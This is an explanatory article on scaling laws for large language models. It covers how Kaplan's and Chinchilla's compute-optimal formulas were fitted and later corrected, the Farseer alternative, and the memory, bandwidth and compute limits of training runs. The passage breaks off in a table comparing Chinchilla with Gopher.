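# Scaling laws for large language models and the memory limits of training

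## Parameters, loss, compute and memory in a training run

A large language model is a neural network that, given a passage of text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and current models have billions or trillions of them. Training adjusts the parameters over a very large body of text to improve the model's predictions.

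Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C). Compute is the total number of additions and multiplications in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train on a given budget. A larger model also takes up more memory on the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic.

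### One training step

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. A transformer is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention block combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Both blocks mostly multiply lists of numbers by large matrices, whose entries, the weights, make up nearly all of the parameters. The same paper counts roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters for a standard design, where the width is the length of the list of numbers representing one token. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters.

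A training run is a series of steps, each using one batch of text. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual batch size. Meta trained Llama 1 on about 4 million tokens per batch and 1.4 trillion tokens in total, or about 350,000 steps.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which tokens pass through the model's layers to produce predictions. The loss is the average penalty for those predictions, so lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, equivalent to guessing evenly among four tokens.

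The backward pass then works from the loss down through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The calculation at each layer uses that layer's inputs from the forward pass, so the accelerator has to keep these intermediate results, called activations, in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

Finally, the optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, uses the gradients to change every parameter slightly. When Hugging Face measured memory use over a step, activations accumulated during the forward pass, and gradients replaced them during the backward pass. The parameters and the optimizer's stored numbers took up memory throughout.

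### Why a token costs six operations per parameter

In the forward pass, the accelerator multiplies each weight by one incoming number per token and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight per token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also counts a combined multiply-add as two operations, because chipmakers do so when they state a chip's speed.

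The backward pass does two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One gives the gradient for the weights. The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs in order to continue the calculation. Each costs as much as the forward multiplication, as the derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows. (How To Scale Your Model is an online textbook that its authors wrote at Google DeepMind.) The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the total is 6:

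C ≈ 6 × N × D

Later calculations use an example run that trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Its compute is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The 6ND estimate leaves out the compute attention uses to compare each token with the others in the context, which grows with the length of the context. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this compute to the rest as the context length divided by eight times the width. At a width of 8,192, a context of 1,024 tokens adds under 2 percent, but a context of about 65,000 tokens doubles the total. The optimizer's arithmetic adds little because it happens once per step, while the forward and backward passes repeat for millions of tokens. Epoch AI found that the 2:1 ratio of backward to forward compute holds with the common optimizers too, and rises to 3:1 only for small batches. 6ND is good enough for an order-of-magnitude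 estimate if the context is not very long.

### What Adam stores

The simplest optimizer multiplies each gradient by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. This works poorly when gradients differ greatly in scale across parameters, as they do in language models. Gradients are also noisy, since each batch is a small sample of the text.

Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, handles both problems by keeping two running averages for every parameter. With g for the current gradient, the updates at each step are:

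m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The suggested settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten steps and v roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. The parameter then moves by α × m/√v, where α is the step size. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

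A parameter moves further per step when its successive gradients agree than when they conflict. With α = 0.001, a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.0001 and one with a steady gradient of 10 both move by 0.001 per step, because the ratio m/√v is 1 for both. A third parameter whose gradient flips between +1 and −1 barely moves, because its average m stays close to zero while v stays close to 1.

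Kingma and Ba listed low memory use among Adam's advantages, which was fair for the models of 2014. By 2020, Kaplan and colleagues could not use Adam for their models above 1 billion parameters because of memory, so they switched to Adafactor, an optimizer that stores a compressed version of the averages. Adam's successor AdamW, which also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, keeps the same two averages. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) writes that AdamW remains the reference optimizer for language models and that each average takes about 4 GB per billion parameters. For the example run, the two averages take 8 TB.

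### Number formats

That figure of 4 GB per billion weights assumes 32-bit numbers (FP32), which take 4 bytes each. The 16-bit format BF16 takes 2 bytes, and 8-bit formats (FP8) take 1. A trillion weights therefore take 4 TB in FP32, 2 TB in BF16 or 1 TB in FP8. Shorter numbers are also faster to multiply. On NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, FP8 matrix multiplication has twice the peak speed of BF16.

BF16 is less precise than FP32. A floating-point number has some bits for its size (the exponent) and some for its digits (the mantissa). BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers the same range, but it has only 7 mantissa bits instead of 23. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives a sum that rounds back to 1. Even a thousand such updates in a row would leave the weight unchanged. Developers therefore keep a second copy of the weights in FP32,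 apply the updates there, and use the 16-bit copy for the forward and backward passes.

According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek-V3 was the first publicly reported training run at very large scale to use FP8 arithmetic. DeepSeek kept the master copy of the weights in FP32. The training state consists of the working weights, the gradients and the optimizer state (Adam's averages and the full-precision copy of the weights), and commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter.

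### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing function sends each token to a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total and uses about 13 billion for each token.

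The compute needed to train a mixture-of-experts model depends on the parameters active for each token, while the memory depends on all of its parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mixtral needs as much compute as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, but all 47 billion of its parameters have to be in memory. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N is therefore the number of active parameters. The model's sparsity is its total parameter count divided by its active count, about 3.6 for Mixtral.

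Newer models are much sparser. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model in which the number of experts rose from 192 to 256 while the number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion, out of 688 billion in total, a sparsity of about 21. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, a sparsity of about 27. The model sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. Mixture-of-experts designs also add traffic between accelerators, because tokens have to travel to the accelerators that hold their experts and back.

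### Capacity, bandwidth and links

People often say that a run is short of "memory" when they mean one of three different limits.

Capacity is how much data an accelerator's memory can hold. If a training step does not fit, the run cannot proceed. Each accelerator in the example run holds 80 GB, the same as an H100, so a trillion-parameter model has to be spread across many of them. A group of accelerators that together hold one working copy of the model is called a replica.

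Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read that memory. If it is too low, the chip has to wait for data. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, so it can do about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Reading one BF16 weight means moving 2 bytes, and each token that uses the weight needs 2 FLOP in the forward pass, so a batch of about 300 tokens gives the chip enough work per byte. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives this threshold and gives an example of a training batch with 16,000 tokens per accelerator, far above it. When a program has to wait on memory, a chip can easily fall to a tenth of its rated speed, according to *How to Scale Your Model*.

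The links between accelerators can also limit training speed. When two accelerators each hold half of a weight matrix, each multiplies its half to get partial sums, which the two must then exchange and add. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, with chips that do 1.97×10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a link that carries 45 GB per second, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic unless the matrix is more than about 8,750 numbers wide. A larger batch does not help, because it increases the arithmetic and the data exchanged in the same proportion.

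NVIDIA publishes all of these figures for the H100 and its newer Rubin accelerator. The arithmetic speeds below are for ordinary dense matrices. The H100 datasheet lists speeds twice as high, but those apply only to matrices with many zeros in a set pattern.

| Per accelerator | H100 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7× |
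| NVLink (fast links to nearby accelerators) | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.3× |
| Peak speed, BF16 | 0.99×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4.0× |
| Peak speed, FP8 | 1.98×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8.8× |

Links to more distant machines are slower still, at 0.45 TB per second for each Rubin accelerator. No run sustains its accelerators' peak arithmetic speed, and the share it achieves is called its utilization. The example run assumes 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second on each accelerator for 90 days, about 40 percent of the H100's BF16 peak.

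### Power laws, and the resource that runs out first

Scaling laws are power laws, which means that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by another fixed factor. Suppose each doubling of a model's parameter count multiplies its loss by 0.95, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured when data was plentiful. A loss of 3.00 would then fall to 2.85 after one doubling, 2.71 after two and 2.57 after three. Halving the loss would take 13 or 14 doublings, or roughly ten thousand times as many parameters. The points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and developers extend that line to predict the loss of models they have not yet trained.

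The power law cannot hold for the total loss indefinitely, because no model can predict text perfectly. Many later formulas therefore apply it only to the excess loss, the part above the lowest loss any model could reach on that text.

As long as the scaling law holds, a larger run gives a lower loss. It also needs more arithmetic, more memory and more communication between accelerators. The first of these to reach its limit is the binding constraint, meaning that more of it would allow a larger or better model.

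Memory is usually said to be the first resource to run out in a training run. The research group EleutherAI wrote in its guide to transformer arithmetic that training costs are "dominated by VRAM considerations" (VRAM is the accelerator's memory). In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) expected only marginal gains in overall performance unless networks improved and accelerators gained memory capacity. Whether memory runs out first depends in particular on how many accelerators a developer has, how long the run may last, and whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts.

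## Fitting a scaling law from small training runs

Training a trillion-parameter model is too expensive to repeat at several sizes, so developers fit a scaling law to much smaller runs and use it to choose the size. The two best-known formulas, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, implied very different ways to divide the same compute between model size and training data. Researchers worked out most of the reasons for the difference in 2024.

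### The procedure

Researchers pick a range of model sizes and training lengths, train a model at each combination, and record the loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times the size of the one before. One of its complete experiments took 1.54×10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute in the example run.

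Fitting a formula means choosing its constants so that its predictions match the recorded losses as closely as possible. For a simple power law, two runs are enough in principle. In the earlier example, where doubling the parameters cut the loss from 3.00 to 2.85, the exponent is ln(3.00/2.85)/ln 2, or about 0.074. Real losses are noisy, so researchers use many runs and a program called a minimizer, which searches for the constants that give the smallest total error.

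Small errors in the constants matter when researchers extrapolate to a much larger model. If the exponent is wrong by 0.006, the predicted loss is off by about 4 percent after a thousandfold increase in size, nearly as much as the improvement from doubling the model's size.

Researchers also use the fit to find the best model size for each compute budget. This size usually follows a power law, N ∝ C^a. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens then grows as C^(1−a). With a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute allows a model ten times as large and ten times as many tokens. With a larger a, more of the added compute goes to model size. OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed about the value of a.

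### The Kaplan scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It contained 22.9 billion tokens, of which they kept 660 million for testing. Most runs used batches of 524,288 tokens for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, so these models read the training data almost six times.

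"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, out of the parameter count N. Plotted against this N, the losses of models with different numbers of layers fell on a single line. The shape of the model made little difference. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

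They fitted a separate power law for each resource:

L(N) = (8.8×10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4×10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1×10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in units of 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP

Each law holds when the other resources are plentiful. L(N) gives the loss of a model that has as much data and training as it can use, and L(C) gives the loss of the best-sized model for each compute budget. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, doubling D by 0.94 and doubling C by 0.97. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, L(N) gives a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of about 10. The large constants in the numerators depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

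A fourth formula combines model size and data:

L(N, D) = [(6.4×10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8×10¹³ / D]^0.103

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.32 with unlimited data, 2.37 with all of WebText2 and 2.62 with a tenth of it. Adding parameters without adding data stops helping once the second term dominates. The formula fitted well except on the smallest datasets, of about 20 million tokens.

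To find the best model size for a given amount of compute C, Kaplan and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal compute. Their batch size was wastefully large for small models, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a smaller batch. After this adjustment, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens, which led them to conclude that "big models may be more important than big data."

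They also noted that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows only as C^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03 under L(D), but it falls as C^−0.05 under L(C). They estimated that the two predictions start to conflict at about 10¹² parameters and 8.6×10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The example run uses about 140 times that much compute. They had no theory to explain the laws, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

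### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 runs. Their models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. People usually call the result the Chinchilla scaling law, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained to test it. The team estimated the best model size in three ways.

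One method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used the training curves. The researchers trained each model size in four separate runs of different lengths and plotted the loss against the compute used so far, C. They then found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. The size of that model grew as C^0.50.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also used a method that fixed the compute in advance. It trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, giving larger models fewer tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. At each budget, the loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models can't learn much from their data and the largest see too little data. Fitting a parabola to each of these curves and taking its lowest point gave the best model size, which grew as C^0.49,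 where C is the compute budget.

Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss that a perfect model would still have on the text. A/N^α is the excess loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the excess loss due to limited training data. To find the best split of a fixed budget, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. Setting the derivative to zero gives

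α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the optimal model size N for a fixed compute budget C, the improvement from making the model 1 percent larger cancels the harm from training on 1 percent fewer tokens. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and model size and data grow at the same rate. With fitted values of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the exponent is about 0.46.

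All three methods gave an exponent close to 0.5, far from Kaplan's 0.73. With an exponent of 0.73, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the model 155 times as large, compared with 32 times for an exponent of 0.50.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-compute experiment on other web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow about equally. The largest budget in the fixed-compute experiment was 3×10²¹ FLOP, and the example run uses 40,000 times as much. At large scale, they had only two comparable models, Chinchilla and the older Gopher, to check the prediction against. They also saw the best model size grow somewhat more slowly at high compute, so a straight power law may overestimate the best size for very large runs.

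### Why the two exponents differ

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the step size the optimizer uses. Developers usually raise it from zero during a warmup and then lower it gradually for the rest of the run, because smaller steps late in training reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it over the same 131 billion tokens in every run. To estimate the loss of a shorter run, they read off the loss partway through a long one, when the learning rate was still high. This overestimated the loss of short runs, because a run planned to stop at that point would already have lowered its learning rate.

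This effect explains a small part of the gap in the exponent. When Porian and colleagues lowered the learning rate over each run's own length, as Hoffmann's team had, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) switched to Hoffmann's approach with models under 5 million parameters, and the exponent rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. A constant learning rate, tuned for each model, also gave 0.49.

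Pearce and Song's own explanation is the embedding table. The number of parameters in the table is the vocabulary size times the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of the width if developers add layers in proportion. The table therefore makes up most of a very small model but little of a large one. Using the model sizes in Hoffmann's experiments, Pearce and Song estimated the total number of parameters as n + 47,491 × n^(1/3), where n is the count without the table. At n = 1 million the total is 5.7 million, while at n = 1.5 billion the table adds only 3.6 percent.

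Leaving the table out makes the exponent look larger. Suppose that tokens should grow in proportion to total parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. When n rises from 1 million to 10 million, total parameters rise only 3.5-fold, from 5.7 million to 20 million, so tokens also rise 3.5-fold. If the table is left out, compute appears to rise 10 × 3.5 = 35-fold while the model grows 10-fold. That implies an exponent of about 0.65, although the exponent for total parameters is 0.5. The implied exponent approaches 0.75 for even smaller models.

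To see what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if the Chinchilla formula were true, Pearce and Song used it to simulate 20 models across Kaplan's size range and fitted a power law without counting the embedding table. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. These gave an exponent of 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy in the same way with two-layer models. The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiments because it applies the Chinchilla formula to models with as few as 790 parameters, whereas Hoffmann's smallest model had tens of millions.

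Porian and colleagues tested more explanations at a larger scale, with over 900 runs on two datasets. They first copied Kaplan's setup and got an exponent of 0.84 to 0.86. This is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before they adjusted for batch size. They then changed the setup one step at a time:

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
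| Also count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many models reuse the embedding table for this, which may be why Kaplan's compute estimates left it out. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no compute, but computing the scores requires multiplying by the whole table. Leaving this step out understates compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in Porian's experiments and by about 90 percent for the smallest. The omission of embedding parameters that Pearce and Song describe is therefore largely the same as the omission of the last layer that Porian describes.

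The warmup in Kaplan's runs lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, this was longer than the best run should have been, so small models had to train on more tokens than they should have needed to get past the warmup. As a result, the best number of tokens rose only slowly with compute, and most of the extra compute appeared to belong in a larger model. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warmup with as many tokens as the model had parameters.

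The remaining problem was the batch size of 524,288 tokens, at which the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and Adam's β₂ separately for each model size. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so Adam had to average the squared gradients over more steps, with β₂ at 0.99 or 0.999 instead of 0.95.

Together these changes account for the whole gap, most of which comes from the last layer and the warmup. The main weakness is that Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer only on small models trained for 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla law recommends. This could have favored the Chinchilla result, but they checked their tuning data and concluded that the effect was probably small. The errors in Kaplan's setup shrink as models grow, because the last layer becomes a tiny share of the compute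 and a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run. Kaplan's exponent described small models in one particular setup and should not have been extended to large ones.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann's parametric formula gave an exponent of 0.46, while the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49, and the reported uncertainty was far too small to explain the difference. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated this in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, reading each run's size and compute from its position and its loss from its color. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left out five runs that had very little data for their size, but including them led to the same main conclusions.

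They found that the published constants were rounded too heavily. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted β as 0.2849 but printed 0.28. Because D is so large, this small change in its exponent makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens.

The minimizer had also stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over hundreds of runs instead of adding them up, which made each remaining improvement hundreds of times smaller and caused the minimizer to stop early. They confirmed this explanation to Besiroglu's team.

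The early stop also explains the narrow uncertainty range. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the range by refitting the formula to many random samples of their runs and measuring how much the constants changed. Each refit also stopped early, so the constants barely moved, and the 80 percent interval for the exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so getting an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or roughly 600,000.

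Their corrected fit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent of N with compute | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

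The corrected exponent of 0.51 agrees with the results of Hoffmann's other two methods. The corrected fit also gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what the Chinchilla model used, while the original constants implied about 70. The corrected constants are the better choice for the Chinchilla formula.

A fit can match the data and still have the wrong constants. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the original and corrected fits both predict a loss of 2.53 with unrounded constants. The original fit attributes 0.48 of this to limited data, while the corrected fit attributes only 0.36 and has a higher loss floor. The original fit's rounded constants give 2.58. The two fits' predictions diverge outside the range of the data because their floors and exponents differ. The corrected fit is still uncertain at large scale, and at 10²⁶ FLOP and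 above it is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

Omitting the floor is another source of error. Kaplan's formulas have no floor, and their exponent for loss against compute was only about 0.05, while the corrected Chinchilla fit has the excess loss falling as C^−0.178. The two figures are compatible because the excess is only part of the total loss. In the example above, it is 0.71 out of 2.53, or 28 percent. If only that part shrinks with an exponent of 0.178, the total shrinks with an exponent of about 0.28 × 0.178 = 0.05. Pearce and Song confirmed this with their simulated runs, where a formula without a floor gave exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Extrapolating from such a formula is risky because the excess becomes a smaller share of the total as models improve, so the total falls more slowly than the formula predicts. Barkeshli and colleagues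 found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

### How robust the Chinchilla result is

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed another problem in Hoffmann's data. Hoffmann's paper lists the parameter count of each of 50 models, along with the number of layers, width and other dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the parameter counts from those dimensions, every one differed from the listed count, by 7.4 percent on average and up to 15.2 percent. A slightly different formula matched the listed counts for 44 of the 50 models.

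Refitting the Chinchilla formula with each of the three sets of parameter counts did not significantly change any of the constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

They then deliberately distorted the counts to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count made the best ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed number is a larger share of a small model's count than of a large one's. Leaving out the embedding table is an error of this second kind, so the test supports Pearce and Song's explanation. However, the whole analysis reused Hoffmann's original losses, so it tests only whether counting errors matter and cannot show whether the law holds for newer data or model designs.

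Barkeshli and colleagues object to the formula itself because it assumes that the effects of model size and data add up, and they know of no strong theoretical reason for this. In their experiments the formula often fitted much worse than the alternatives. They prefer to train a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, use it to fill in the gaps between their runs, and fit power laws to the result. This gave lower errors on held-out runs. Their experiments on ordinary text used two-layer models that read 100 tokens at a time, so their evidence comes from a much smaller scale than Hoffmann's.

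### Farseer

*Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed Farseer, a replacement for the Chinchilla formula. The team, mainly at the Chinese company StepFun, trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on H100 accelerators. At the speed assumed for the example run, that is about 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.6 percent of the example run's compute.

The Chinchilla formula implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the loss fell at each model size when they increased the data by a factor of 1.4. The drop depended on the model's size. In Farseer, every part of the formula therefore changes with N:

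L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) / D^A(N)

U(N) is the loss that remains with unlimited data, B(N) sets the size of the data term, and A(N) sets how quickly that term shrinks as data grows. Each has the form exp(a × N^c + b) with its own three constants, so Farseer has nine constants, compared with five in the Chinchilla formula. With the published constants, A(N) is about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters and 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. Doubling the data therefore shrinks the data term by about 25 percent for the smaller model and 13 percent for the larger one.

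The best evidence for Farseer is its accuracy on runs left out of the fit. Li and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of six other runs, including one of a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same data. By Kaplan's compute law, an error of 2.68 percent is as large as the reduction in loss from using about 70 percent more compute, and an error of 0.50 percent is as large as the reduction from using about 10 percent more. After a new fit to smaller models trained on a mixture of English and Chinese text, Farseer also predicted the loss of a 3.2-billion-parameter model on that mixture to within 0.1 percent.

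Farseer and the Chinchilla law imply different model sizes for the same compute. In the Chinchilla law, the best number of tokens per parameter stays near 20, while in Farseer it rises steadily with compute. Li and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 trained on more tokens per parameter, in line with Farseer. This is weak support, because small models are also cheaper to run after training, which gives developers another reason to train them for longer.

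The extra constants also make Farseer harder to fit. When Li and colleagues fitted all nine at once, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done with their five, the minimizer found no good solution in more than 30,000 attempts from different starting points. The errors were about ten times as large as with Li and colleagues' own method, which fits the data term separately for each model size, finds smooth curves through the results, and then fits what is left over.

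Farseer is also sensitive to rounding. The paper gives one of the constants in U(N) as −0.021, and at 25 billion parameters, rounding it to three decimal places can change U(N) by almost 3 percent, several times Farseer's reported error. Anyone using the formula needs the unrounded values. Farseer also has no floor on loss, because U(N) falls toward zero as N grows, so the formula must fail at some size beyond those that Li and colleagues tested.

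Li and colleagues left the embedding table out of N, against Pearce and Song's advice. When they included it, their prediction for the 25.1-billion-parameter model was more than four times worse. This choice probably does not explain why their best ratio rises with compute, because in the Kaplan case leaving the table out made the ratio fall. A bigger limitation is that all the models in the experiments were dense, had a design similar to Llama, and were trained on two mixtures of text. The team had only begun to test mixture-of-experts models.

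## Choosing the model size for a compute budget

A developer usually knows the compute budget early, because it follows from the number of accelerators and the time they are available. Each accelerator in the example run sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3.1×10²¹ FLOP over 90 days, so about 38,600 of them supply 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. The scaling law then gives the model size and number of training tokens that minimize loss for that budget. Developers often choose a different size because they expect heavy use of the model, lack enough training text, or are training a mixture-of-experts model.

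### The compute-optimal split

Under the Chinchilla formula, the best split of a budget satisfies α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best size itself:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

With the corrected constants from Besiroglu's team, the exponent is 0.513 and G is about 0.12. For the example run's budget, the best model has about 1.1 trillion parameters and trains on 18 trillion tokens, or 16 per parameter. Hoffmann's original unrounded constants give 460 billion parameters and 43 trillion tokens for the same budget. The fitting error therefore reduced the recommended model size, and the memory the model needs, by a factor of more than two.

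Since the corrected α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale, and many developers simply use D = 20N. The compute is then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

N = √(C/120)

For a budget of 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, this gives 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the figures for the example run. Quadrupling the budget would double both.

Hoffmann and colleagues published a table of such estimates from their training-curve method. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, it lists 1.27×10²⁶ FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens, both about 6 percent more than the simple rule gives. For 10 trillion parameters, it lists 1.3×10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. These estimates are rough. For 175 billion parameters, the table gives 3.7 trillion tokens, while the paper's text gives 4.2 trillion. The corrected fit gives a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at this scale,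 so the example run's best size could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 trillion parameters.

A moderate error in the size costs little. The corrected formula gives these values for the example run's budget:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 80 trillion | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
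| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| 2 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| 4 trillion | 5 trillion | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

For a fixed compute budget, halving the model from its compute-optimal size raises the excess loss by about 4 percent. Since the excess loss of well-balanced runs falls as C^−0.178, this is equivalent to losing about 20 percent of the compute. A model a quarter of the optimal size reaches the same loss as a well-balanced run with about half the compute. A developer who is short of memory can therefore halve the model with only a modest increase in loss, provided that enough text is available.

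### Chinchilla against Gopher

Before 2022, developers used most of their extra compute to train larger models. Most of the largest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The table below applies N = √(C/120) to the compute used to train three of these models and Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) | Best size at 20 tokens per parameter |
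|---|---|---|---|---|---|
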